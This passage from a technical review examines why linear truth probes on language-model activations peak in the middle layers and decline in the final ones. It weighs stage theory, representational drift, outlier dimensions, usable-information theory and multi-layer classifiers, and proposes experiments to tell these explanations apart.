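This kind of compression may matter little for truth probes. A truth probe compares the last token's vector across many statements and doesn't use the first token's vector, so the vectors it reads could vary as much as ever while the text as a whole counts as compressed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the feed-forward part's contribution to the first token's long vector in the first layer of Llama 3 8B. The compression and the concentration of attention both disappeared, which showed that the long vector causes them. They didn't measure whether probes in the middle layers then did worse.

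Their other experiments support a late decline more directly. They trained linear probes at every layer on school science questions and other tasks, and accuracy peaked between 25 and 75 per cent of the way through the network, then fell. On the same science questions, answers read out with the logit lens barely improved until about the middle, then kept improving up to the last layer. So the information becomes harder for a probe to read over the same layers in which the model's own answer improves. But the probes start to decline before the refining phase begins at 85 per cent, so that phase can't explain the whole fall. The compressed phase also covers about two thirds of the network, so almost any middle-layer peak would lie within it.

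In multilingual models, the division between stages depends on language. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, followed the vector of a prompt's last token through models trained mostly on English. At first the vector is far from that of any output token. In the middle layers, it can be decoded into a correct next word, but the English version gets a higher probability than the version in the prompt's language. In the last layers, the vector moves to the prompt's language. They call these regions input space, concept space and output space. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) describes three such phases as the main current theory, but disputes that the middle phase is the same for all languages, because its results suggest that this phase is largely centred on English.

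Concept space seems a natural place for truth, since whether Paris is in France doesn't depend on the language of the sentence. Concept space does not correspond exactly to the second stage of Lad and colleagues and probably overlaps with their third, because the next word can already be read from concept space, while the model has made little progress towards predicting it in their second stage.

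### Blurred boundaries and a missing cause

Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer may perform several stages at once. In the abstract of the published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), they call the stages a hypothesis. They also warn that their results are averages and that individual tokens may follow different paths. This matters for truth probes, which usually read one unusual token, the full stop at the end of a statement. Its features might be ready much earlier or later than those of an average token.

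Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of a statement becomes readable later when checking it takes arithmetic than when it takes only recall. For longer sums, it is still emerging well into the half of the layers where prediction is supposed to take over. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder maths problems, or questions that need more steps, use deeper layers. They weighted each layer by its influence on later tokens and calculated the average depth, which stayed about the same at every level of difficulty. Both findings can be right, because an average over all layers could stay the same while one particular result, such as whether a sum is correct, becomes readable later.

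Their results on model size fit stage theory better. They trained linear maps to predict the vectors of Qwen2.5 14B from those of Qwen2.5 1.5B, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model seems to spread the same work over more layers. In Wu and Wei's sweep, the truth signal also peaks at almost the same relative depth in these two models, as one would expect if the stages stretched with the network. The signal peaks later in the 72B model, which the maps did not cover.

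A more basic objection is that naming a stage does not explain the decline. Saying that probe accuracy falls because the model has entered the prediction stage mostly restates that accuracy falls while prediction improves. Defenders of the theory can reply that it also rests on interventions, such as deleting and swapping layers, and not just on matching curves. Removing the first layer ruins the model, while removing a middle one usually doesn't.

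That reply supports some boundaries better than others. Deletions and swaps do the most damage at the two ends, which distinguishes the ends from the middle. They are much weaker evidence for the boundary between the second and third stages, which matters most for truth. There is one sign of a change there. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues compared what layers added to the residual stream before and after a swap, and the pattern changed sharply about halfway through the network. Swapping neighbours is also weak evidence about the order of distant layers. If layers 10 and 11 can trade places, they may do similar work, but layers 10 and 25 could do entirely different work. Csordás and colleagues also note that models are much less robust to such changes on maths problems than on other tasks.

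More importantly, these interventions measured next-token predictions and benchmark scores, not truth-probe accuracy. To test whether late layers cause the decline in probe accuracy, one could delete a block of them, train a new truth probe on the shortened model's final-layer vector, and check whether the probe's accuracy stays near the peak. If it does, the deleted layers would be a likely cause, whatever stage they belong to.

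### How this differs from output specialisation

Stage theory is about the order in which a model computes things, while output specialisation is about what training rewards the last layers for keeping. Either could be true without the other. A model could build features first and predictions second and still leave truth easy to read in its last layers. The training objective could also cause a model to lose information about truth gradually across layers, without any distinct stages.

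If the order of the stages determines where the peak falls, the peak should move with the stage boundaries and come later in models where prediction neurons appear later, whether or not the next token depends on truth. Under output specialisation, the peak should instead vary with whether the next token depends on truth, wherever the stages fall. Training checkpoints offer another way to compare the two views. In the Pythia models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the very long first vector, the compression and the concentrated attention all appear together at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Truth probes trained at each checkpoint could show whether the middle-layer peak appears at the same time or develops gradually as the model gets better at predicting text.

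## The view that the truth signal changes form between layers

Output specialisation and stage theory suggest that late layers weaken the truth signal or convert it into something else. A third possibility, called representational drift, is that the signal survives and only changes form. Belrose and colleagues used the term in 2023 for the problem that "features may be represented differently at different layers of the network".

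If the truth signal changes form between layers, that would explain why a probe trained at layer 15 fails at layer 30. But the accuracy reported for each layer comes from a new probe trained at that layer, so this view also needs an explanation for why a probe fitted to the late form is less accurate than one fitted to the middle-layer form.

### What the tuned lens corrects

Belrose and colleagues studied next-token predictions, not truth. The logit lens uses weights fitted to the last layer, and it gave poor results on several models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

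Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned translation step for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A · h + b).

Each layer has its own square matrix A and vector b. The vector b stands in for what the skipped layers add on average, and A can rotate and stretch the intermediate vector into the form that the last layer uses. Training adjusts both to reproduce the model's own final predictions. With this correction, the predictions were better than the logit lens's and tended to improve smoothly up to the last layer.

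Researchers already retrain truth probes at every layer, which lets the probes adapt to each layer much as the tuned lens does. The problem that the tuned lens corrects therefore does not affect the layer profile of probe accuracy.

Belrose and colleagues also used the term for something they measured directly, by comparing the covariance matrices of the vectors at different layers. In Pythia 12B, once they had removed two outlier entries, the matrices grew steadily less alike the further apart the layers were. In many models the last layer differed sharply from those before it. A translator trained for one layer worked nearly as well on its neighbours, and it performed worse on other layers the more their covariances differed (a rank correlation of −0.78). The form therefore seems to change gradually through most of the network.

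Later researchers have accepted the idea of drift more consistently than they have used learned translators to correct for it. Lad and colleagues used the logit lens in their work on stages, and Marín used a version without learned translators. In Marín's LLaMA-2 13B runs with a wrong answer attached, the lens gave the wrong token about 11.5 times the probability of the right one, and this preference was strongest 85 per cent of the way through the network. Without translators, it is hard to say whether the preference forms that late or forms earlier and only then becomes readable by the unembedding.

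Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it. Chat training therefore seems to change the form of the vectors only a little, so drift probably doesn't explain why the late decline is steeper in base models than in their chat versions.

### What a retrained probe can undo

Between layers, the truth direction can turn (rotation), the whole vector can grow or shrink (rescaling), and other features can start to vary more along the truth direction (crowding). These changes are easy to confuse, but they affect a retrained probe very differently.

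Suppose that at layer 15 a probe's scores for true and false statements form two bell curves of equal spread, where "spread" means standard deviation. With the boundary halfway between them, the accuracy is

Φ(gap / (2 × spread)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x spreads above its centre. If the gap is 3 spreads, the accuracy is Φ(1.5), or 93.3 per cent. The table shows what happens at a later layer under different changes, assuming that the spread is the same in every direction and that each probe uses the average vector of the new layer as its centre.

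| Change since layer 15 | Layer-15 probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Whole vector doubles in length | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Truth direction turns by 60 degrees | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Truth direction turns by 90 degrees | 50.0% | 93.3% |
| Spread widens until the gap is 2 spreads | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 90-degree turn and wider spread | 50.0% | 84.1% |

Rotation can ruin a probe trained before the rotation without reducing the accuracy of a retrained one. The same is true of any change that multiplies every vector by one invertible matrix A, because if the old weights were w, the new weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w give every statement the same score as before. Rotation and uniform rescaling therefore have no effect on an accuracy profile made from ideal linear probes.

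Crowding does lower the retrained probe's accuracy. If the gap narrows from 3 spreads to 2, AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.921, which is close to the late decline that Wu and Wei measured in the 3B Qwen2.5 model.

But a single unrelated feature rarely lowers accuracy that much, because the probe can tilt away from it. Suppose the city's fame comes to vary enormously along a direction at an angle θ to the truth direction. The best linear probe then ignores the fame direction and keeps a fraction sin θ of the gap. At 80 degrees it keeps 98.5 per cent of the gap and is still 93.0 per cent accurate. Accuracy would fall to 84.1 per cent only if the angle were about 42 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so crowding has to come from features closely aligned with truth, or from a great many features that each reduce the gap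 a little.

### How far the truth direction turns

Poulis and colleagues compared the truth directions at every pair of layers in Llama-3.1-8B using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the tasks that need only facts (F0 to F2) and the two-city comparison (F3), the directions differ across the early layers. A sharp change follows in the middle layers, after which the directions are much more alike. The late directions are less alike for the longer counting tasks and the sums.

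Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so even a modest similarity between layers is unlikely to be chance. For simple facts, the truth direction stabilizes over the same late layers where probe accuracy starts to decline in other studies. This fits poorly with any explanation that attributes the decline to the direction continuing to turn.

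Some of the change in probe direction across early layers may not be drift either. Probes trained on plain city sentences mostly follow the polarity direction in early layers and the general truth direction in later ones. A low similarity between the probes at layers 7 and 16 could therefore mean that they detect different information, rather than the same information in a new form, as drift would imply. Training every probe on both plain and negated sentences would remove most of this ambiguity.

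Logistic regression's weights also tilt in response to other features, such as fame. If the fame direction moves between two layers, the weights change even if the truth direction stays the same. Comparing mass-mean directions as well would show how much of the change comes from the truth direction.

Poulis and colleagues also calculated a ratio closer to the gap and spread in the invented example. It divides the squared distances of the true and false averages from the overall average by the variance within the two groups. The ratio is 2.25 for two bell curves 3 spreads apart and 1 for curves 2 spreads apart. In their data, it peaked at different layers for different tasks. But the ratio includes variation in all 4,096 dimensions, and a probe can ignore most of that variation, so a falling ratio can overstate crowding.

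Their measurements at layer 25 show that a truth signal can be usable while accounting for little of the total variance. The truth direction accounts for 17 per cent of the variance for plain city sentences, 3.3 per cent for the two-city comparison and 1.0 per cent for one-step sums, yet probes do very well on all three. If the variance were spread evenly, each direction would account for about 0.02 per cent.

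### The angle between right and wrong answers

Marín also describes a rotation, but his angle is between vectors from two runs at the same layer. For each question, he subtracted the vector of a run with no answer attached from the vectors of the runs with the right and the wrong answer. The mean ratio of the two displacement vectors' lengths stays within 5.5 per cent of 1 at every depth, but their cosine similarity falls from 1.00 at the embedding layer to between 0.65 and 0.80 in the middle layers.

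For two vectors of equal length r at a cosine of 0.7, the distance between their ends is

r × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) ≈ 0.77r.

Right and wrong answers move the vector by similar amounts in increasingly different directions. For a truth probe to work, the difference between them must also point roughly the same way for many questions. The angle between the two movements also doesn't determine whether the truth direction at layer 14 matches the one at layer 30.

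The angle may partly reflect the choice of words, because the right and wrong answers are different tokens, and any two different tokens would probably produce some angle. Marín acknowledges that his experiment lacks a random-token control. The starting cosine of 1.00 is also puzzling, because three unrelated embeddings of equal length would give about 0.5. The higher value suggests that the two runs share most of their vector at the position he read.

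His numbers contain one hint of crowding. The ratio of the two lengths varies more from question to question at the last layer than at the midpoint in all six models with usable results. In Gemma 2 2B, the ratio's standard deviation rises from 0.07 to 0.22. Marín didn't test whether this variation has a component along the truth direction, which would make probing late layers harder.

### Outlier dimensions and growing vectors

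Late layers often have a few vector entries that are much larger or more variable than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call them rogue dimensions. They studied 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, one entry averages 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. In the late layers of all four models, between one and five such entries largely determine the cosine similarity between tokens. These entries respond especially strongly to full stops, the token that many truth probes read.

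Earlier researchers had found that similarity between word vectors in the last layers barely matched people's similarity ratings, and some had concluded that those layers represent meaning poorly. Timkey and van Schijndel standardised each entry of the vectors by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After that, late layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better. The late layers had contained the information, but a few entries had dominated the similarity scores and obscured it.

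This result doesn't directly apply to truth probes, because a probe can learn to give a rogue entry almost no weight, whereas cosine similarity has no weights to adjust. Standardising is also an invertible linear transformation, so it can't improve an ideal linear probe.

Real probes fall short of the ideal, and the simplest ones are the most affected by noisy entries. Suppose ordinary entries separate true from false by 3 spreads, as before, and one rogue entry unrelated to truth has a spread of 100. With 1,000 true and 1,000 false training sentences, the two averages for the rogue entry will typically differ by 4 or 5 by chance. A mass-mean probe without the covariance correction uses that difference as a weight, so its scores consist almost entirely of noise from the rogue entry and its accuracy on new sentences is close to 50 per cent. After standardisation, the chance difference shrinks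 to about 0.045 spreads and accuracy returns to about 93 per cent.

Logistic regression can correct for a rogue entry, but it may need more training steps or more data. A penalty on large weights, which Poulis and colleagues use, can also hold it back, because a truth signal carried by small values needs large weights. They also subtract the mean, which removes a large constant value but leaves a large spread. Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean wasn't enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Refitting the probes on standardised vectors would be an easy way to check how much of a late decline comes from poor conditioning, where some directions vary so much more than others that the useful ones are hard to find in training.

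Residual stream vectors also tend to get longer with depth. In GPT-2 XL, their length grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in all. At that rate, a truth signal written at layer 20 and then left unchanged would have about 40 per cent of its original size relative to the stream by layer 41. One likely reason for the growth is that each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, which makes it hard to write exactly the vector that would cancel an old feature but easy to write new features at a larger size. In some other open models, the residual stream shrinks with depth.

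Larger features added by later layers hurt a retrained probe only if they vary from statement to statement along the truth direction. At each layer, researchers could separately measure the gap between true and false statements and the spread within each group, along the retrained probe's direction. A growing spread would point to crowding. A gap that shrank in absolute terms would mean that later layers were cancelling the signal, as output specialisation suggests.

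*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) provides some indirect evidence, although it did not study truth. Fernando and Guitchounts found that individual entries of the residual stream keep strong continuity from layer to layer, which is evidence against abrupt changes of form. They also found that activations become denser with depth. Denser activations give other features more opportunities to overlap with truth.

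### Boundaries that bend

A linear probe can also lose accuracy without crowding if the truth direction depends on the kind of statement. Suppose half the statements separate along one direction and half along another at right angles to it, each with a gap of 3 spreads. The best single linear probe points halfway between the two directions. It keeps about 71 per cent of the gap for each kind and is 85.6 per cent accurate, while separate probes for each kind would reach 93.3 per cent. If the two directions were opposite, a single linear probe would perform at chance. A curved boundary can recover some of this loss if the vector also encodes the kind of statement.

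*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) describes something similar in models' reasoning. The researchers found a truth signal, but it was entangled with the pattern of reasoning, such as making a plan or retrieving a fact. To explain why the boundary looked noisy, they hypothesize that the overall geometry of truth is "likely piecewise linear", so a linear probe works well only within a single pattern. The signal was clearest when they combined activations over whole sentences.

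To explain the late decline, the boundary would also have to bend more in late layers than in middle ones. Some evidence from simple facts goes against this, since plain and negated sentences about cities come to share a direction by the middle layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Results on harder tasks fit the idea better, because probes trained on plain facts transfer poorly to counting tasks at layer 25.

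### Reading the changes instead of the layers

If truth-related information appears in different forms at different depths, a classifier that follows it through the whole network should do better than one that reads a single layer. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, built such a classifier. They attached each candidate answer to a question, ran the text through the model, and calculated how much each layer changed the vector at each token:

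d(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ+1) − h(t, ℓ),

where t is the token and ℓ the layer. They fed these differences one by one into an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence in order and keeps a running memory. The LSTM has 4.76 million parameters and learns to judge whether the answer is correct.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was trained on one question dataset at a time and tested on the eight others. For each of the eight training sets used, it did better than a linear probe on the middle layer, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points and by 5.7 on average.

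The table gives average accuracy on the eight unfamiliar datasets after training on two sets of school science questions, ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy.

| Classifier | What it reads | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Middle layer | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| LSTM | Middle layer, all tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| LSTM | All layers, last token | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| Order-blind network | All layers and tokens | 73.2% | 72.8% |
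| LSTM on changes | All layers and tokens | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| LSTM on raw vectors | All layers and tokens | 83.6% | 76.6% |

The LSTM does no better than the linear probe when it reads one layer, so its extra flexibility doesn't explain the gain. Reading several layers does help. The order of the layers and tokens also matters, since a network given the same changes without their order does worse.

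The case for reading the changes between layers instead of the vectors themselves is weaker. Damirchi and colleagues argue that subtracting one layer from the next removes static information about the words, which a classifier might otherwise use as a shortcut. But adding all the changes to a token's starting vector gives its final vector, so the two versions carry the same information apart from that starting vector. The raw vectors worked better on ARC-Challenge, and the two performed almost equally on ARC-Easy. The changes had a clear advantage only after training on OpenBookQA, with 76.8 per cent against 69.9. The size of the changes alone did not consistently predict correctness across models and datasets.

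*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports a method that uses each change together with the state it started from. On reasoning benchmarks not used in training, it chose answers up to 12 per cent more accurately than the best method that used changes alone, and up to 21 per cent more accurately than single-layer probes. Although it was trained only on reasoning problems, it also worked on factual completion and fact-checking.

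These results could mean that layers carry truth-related information in complementary forms. A simpler explanation is that every layer holds the same signal with partly independent noise, and combining layers averages some of the noise away. Comparing an LSTM trained on only the last third of the layers with one trained on the middle third would show more directly whether the late layers still hold a signal that a single-layer linear probe misses.

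## Is truth information lost in the final layers or only harder to read?

If the final layers discard truth information, no probe on the last vector can recover it, but if they only store it in a form that a linear probe can't read, a more flexible probe could. Most of the evidence so far comes from linear probes, which would do worse at the last layer in either case. Information theory seems to offer a quick answer because it strictly limits what a layer can do to the information it receives.

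### What a layer can add

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. When half the statements in a dataset are true, the uncertainty about truth is one bit, so a vector's information about truth lies between 0 and 1 bit. The data-processing inequality is a theorem about this quantity. If t(X) is any function of X alone, then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

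Computation can throw away information about Y but can't add any.

Let H(ℓ) be the vectors at all token positions entering layer ℓ. The model computes H(ℓ+1) from H(ℓ) and its weights, so H(ℓ+1) can't hold more information about truth than H(ℓ). The weights may store a great deal about cities and countries, but they are the same for every statement, so they are part of the function that maps H(ℓ) to H(ℓ+1), not part of the data.

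Total information about truth is therefore highest at the input and can only stay level or fall after that. The words of "The city of Paris is in France." determine whether the sentence is true, so their embeddings, taken in order, already contain all the information about its truth. Yet in the sweep by Wu and Wei, probes on the first layer did little better than guessing. Truth becomes easier to read toward the middle layers, but the total information does not increase.

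The inequality applies to a whole layer, but it doesn't limit a single token's vector, such as the one a last-token readout uses, in the same way. The embedding of a full stop is the same in every sentence, so it starts with no information about truth. Attention then lets the full stop's vector gain information that earlier tokens already had. The masked-word model in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* could recover information about a token in its top two layers in the same way. That information must have come from other tokens, because a whole layer can't recover what it has lost.

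*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of Llama-3.2-1B's vectors at fixed positions across 262,144 sampled sentences. Entropy measures how varied the vectors are, which gives a rough idea of how much information a position gathers. At the same position, deeper layers had higher entropy. Most of that variety has nothing to do with truth, but it suggests that late vectors do not lack information about the text.

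### Whether the last vector still determines the text

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves a stronger result, that different prompts give a model different last-token vectors and continue to do so during training. The proof depends on some conditions, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2 meets all of them. In principle, then, a model's final vectors determine the prompt exactly, but computing the prompt from them efficiently is difficult.

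If the final vector determines the text, and the text determines whether the statement is true, then the final vector still contains the truth information, and strictly speaking none is lost. A proof about exact numbers ignores the rounding that computers do, but even at 16 bits per entry, the final vector of Qwen3-1.7B holds 32,768 bits, far more than the roughly 138 needed to specify an eight-token sentence from its vocabulary.

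This result does little to explain the late decline. Someone who reconstructed the sentence from the last vector would still have to know where Paris is to judge whether the sentence is true, just as if they had read it directly. By the same standard, the input embeddings contain as much information about truth as the middle layers, though probes can barely detect it in the embeddings. A useful measure has to depend on what whoever or whatever is reading the vector is able to do.

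### Information that a particular reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that accounts for an observer's limited computation. Its example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't. Decrypting them lets a human reader predict much more about the plans, even though it doesn't increase the mutual information.

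Their definition starts from a family V of allowed readers, for example all logistic probes. Each reader f takes an input x and gives a probability to each possible label y. The uncertainty that remains after reading X is the lowest average loss any reader in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y).

Usable information is the amount by which this beats the best reader in V that sees no input at all:

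I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X).

With balanced labels, the best a predictor can do without any input is to give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If a logistic probe lowers the average loss to 0.30, the usable information is 0.39 nats, or 57 per cent of the maximum. When V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. Enlarging V never reduces the true usable information. However, Xu and colleagues show that their guarantee on the estimate becomes looser for more complex families, so a larger probe may need more labels to show an advantage.

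Usable information can rise and then fall while total information stays the same. Suppose each sentence places a city in France or Australia, and a model represents it as a vector with two entries, c and n. The entry c is 1 if the city is in France and −1 if it is in Australia, and n is 1 if the sentence names France and −1 if it names Australia. All four combinations are equally common, and the sentence is true when c × n = 1. Each layer multiplies the second entry by the first, so the vector changes from (c, n) to (c, c × n) after one layer and back to (c, n) after two. A linear probe can therefore separate true from false sentences perfectly after the first layer, but not before it or after the second, even though all three vectors contain the same information.

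| Layer | Entries | AUROC of best linear probe | Linearly usable information | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | c, n | 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Middle | c, c × n | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Late | c, n | 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the middle layer, the second entry is the truth value. The late layer multiplies it by c again, which restores n because c × c = 1. A linear probe can read truth only from the middle layer, but no step loses information, and a small network that can multiply two numbers reads truth perfectly from every layer.

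Processing can increase usable information without contradicting the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a feature computed from the input creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable. Information can also become less usable. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information but low usable information.

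Researchers have also measured usable information directly, layer by layer. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (2024) describes a way to do this without fine-tuning the model. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) uses the measure to study how much models draw on a supplied passage. In Llama models, the values were generally higher in intermediate layers than in the final one. They stayed high and kept rising across some layers, then leveled off or fell in deeper ones. This resembles the truth-probe profile, though for a different kind of content. But the measure depends on the reader used to extract the information, so a decline doesn't show whether a more capable reader would also find less.

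The late decline therefore raises the narrower question of whether a practical probe, not much larger than a linear one, can recover from the last layer what a linear probe finds at the peak.

### Probes with curved boundaries

Wu and Wei replaced their linear probe with a one-hidden-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP). With a million labels, an MLP of width 256 changed AUROC by −0.001 ± 0.011 on average across 13 base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3 families. Widths of 16 and 64 changed it by −0.003 and −0.004. They also tried low-rank heads, which apply two linear maps in a row. Two such maps combine into a single linear map, so as expected, these heads almost always scored the same as the linear probe.

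They put these heads on the layer they had selected for the linear probe. At that layer, a linear probe reads truth about as well as a small network does. This doesn't settle the question for the last layer, because a curved boundary could add nothing at the peak and still recover most of the accuracy lost by the end.

Some older evidence from nonlinear probes favours the view that truth information is lost in the final layers over the view that it is only harder to read. When Servedio and colleagues reran Azaria and Mitchell's small nonlinear networks on Llama-2-7B, accuracy was about ten points lower at the last layer than at layer 16. But these networks were trained on far fewer labels than Wu and Wei's, and without a linear probe trained on the same vectors, we can't tell how much of the decline the nonlinear networks recovered. Adarsh and colleagues found that MLP probes did worse than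 linear ones, which suggests that small networks don't always learn well from datasets of this kind.

Two other papers come close to the right comparison. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trains a similar three-layer network at six layers, including the last, but reports only the best layer for each model and probe. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains linear probes and MLPs with 256 hidden units to detect falsehoods, but only at six depths from 0.3 to 0.9, which leaves out the final tenth of the network.

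A result on a different task illustrates how late layers could hold information that is hard to read. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests whether decoders can recover a model's answer in tasks such as giving a word's first letter. In one case, the logit lens and the tuned lens ranked the right answer among their top ten tokens only 8 per cent of the time. An MLP probe at layer 38 of 42 did so 91 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for a control probe that measured how well the network could do without real information.

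This is limited support for hidden information. The two lenses aren't trained on the right answers, so an ordinary linear probe might have recovered those answers too. Top-ten scoring is also lenient when the answers are letters of the alphabet. The MLP made this kind of difference in about 7 per cent of the combinations tested.

### More labels

A last-layer probe might also need more labeled examples to find the same signal. If the useful direction is hard to pick out among directions that vary more, the last-layer probe's accuracy will catch up with the middle-layer probe's as labels are added.

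Wu and Wei removed one obstacle of this kind. They standardised the activations, so a few very large entries couldn't dominate the fit, and they tried eight strengths of the penalty on large weights. In their fits, the 0.5B model's probe needs about 1,800 labels to cover half the distance from guessing to its lowest possible error, and the 72B model's probe needs about 15. At the 100,000 labels of the layer sweep, the share of the distance still to cover is

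1 / (1 + (D / D₀)^0.61),

where D is the number of labels and D₀ the halfway number. That is 8 per cent for the 0.5B model and less than half a per cent for the 72B model.

These figures describe the selected layer, and a probe on the last layer could learn more slowly. In the 0.5B model, the last-token probe's error at the selected layer is about 0.26 with a million labels. Suppose a last-layer probe could eventually reach the same error but needed more labels to do so. By a rough calculation, it would need a halfway number of about 60,000, some 35 times that of the selected layer, to lag by 0.084 at 100,000 labels. With a million labels, the gap should then shrink to about 0.03. If it stayed near 0.08, a shortage of labels would be an unlikely explanation. Wu and Wei trained probes with a million labels, but they report the full layer sweep only at 100,000.

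### Other tokens and all layers at once

If truth information is missing from the last token's final vector, it can't have moved to another token, because attention never carries information from later tokens to earlier ones. Earlier tokens may still hold their own copies, though.

Wu and Wei compared probes on the last token with probes on an average of the last 64 positions and on a learned weighting of those positions. With 100 labels, the last token had the lowest error in all three models. With 10,000 labels, the learned weighting did better than the last token by 0.046 at 1.5B, 0.040 at 7B and 0.025 at 32B. With a million labels, its lead at 32B shrank to 0.008. So some usable information about truth is outside the last token, at least for a probe with a moderate number of labels. They chose the layer from those 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the way through the model, so these results also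 don't show what information other tokens hold in the final layers.

They also tested a probe that reads every layer at every token. It sums linear scores from all the layers at each token, smooths the sums along the text, and takes the highest. For the 7B model it has 100,352 weights, against 3,584 for the single-layer probe. With few labels it does worse than the single-layer probe, by up to 0.28 in AUROC at 32 labels on the 72B model. With a million labels it does better, by 0.08 on the 0.5B model and by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models.

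In the largest models, a linear probe can get nearly all the truth information it could get from the whole network by reading one well-chosen layer at one token. In the smallest, other layers or other tokens add something, but the comparison doesn't show which, because the larger probe reads both. The comparison also doesn't test whether truth information is lost in the final layers, since a probe that reads the peak layer would do well even if the last layer held none.

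A method called conditional probing would suit the question better. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), Hewitt and colleagues used it in 2021 to measure what a deeper layer adds to the word embeddings. They trained one probe on a baseline B and another on B joined to the deeper layer H:

I_V(H → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, H).

Deeper layers carried more information beyond the embeddings than separate comparisons had suggested. To test this for truth, one could use the peak layer as the baseline B and the last layer as H. A clear gain from adding H would mean that the last layer holds information about truth that the peak layer lacks, even though a probe on the last layer alone is less accurate. Swapping the two layers would measure how much information about truth the peak layer holds that the last layer lacks.

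### A count that stays readable

Counting provides the clearest case of information surviving to the last layers. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five chat models how many times a word appears in a list such as "apple apple apple". When the word appeared ten times, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly.

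At each layer he trained a linear probe to predict the count from the last token's vector. He scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Xu and colleagues show that R² is proportional to usable information when the reader is linear and predicts a number with bell-shaped errors of fixed spread.

| Model | Answer for ten words | Depth where wrong answer settles | R² for the count |
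|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 87.5% | 0.997 where wrong answer settles |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 92.8% | Above 0.99 in early and middle layers, 0.93 at last layer |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 85.7% | 0.977 where wrong answer settles |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | None | 0.995 at peak, 0.86 at last layer |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | None | 0.985 at peak, 0.84 at last layer |

In the failing models, a feed-forward block at 85 to 93 per cent of depth raises the score of the wrong number. Venkatesh's probes can still read the count there, so the block seems to add a wrong answer alongside the right one, although he writes that it overwrites the count. Removing the block's output from Llama-3.2-1B never produced the right answer for a list of ten. In the 3B model, replacing the output with its average on other prompts moved the scores towards the right number at every length tested, and for a list of ten the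 answer changed from 14 to 11.

This suggests that the models use the information poorly rather than lose it. A linear probe can also still read the count in these models. But the study tested counts, not truth, and each probe had only 13 prompts, one for each list length from 3 to 15. Longer lists make longer prompts, so the probes may have detected prompt length rather than the count.

The R² falls further in the two models that count correctly, which fits output specialisation. Qwen2.5 writes numbers one digit at a time, so for every count from 10 to 15 the next token is "1", and its last layer doesn't need to distinguish 11 from 14 until the model has written it. Llama-3.2 writes "14" as a single token, so it has to produce the whole number at once. Venkatesh doesn't test this explanation, and differences between the model families could also explain the gap.

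### The missing experiment

No one seems to have compared linear and nonlinear truth probes on the same last-layer vectors with enough labels to trust both results. Wu and Wei's data would suit this comparison because they test on relations left out of training, so a flexible probe could hardly succeed by memorising facts. Their two smallest models are the best candidates because they show the largest late decline.

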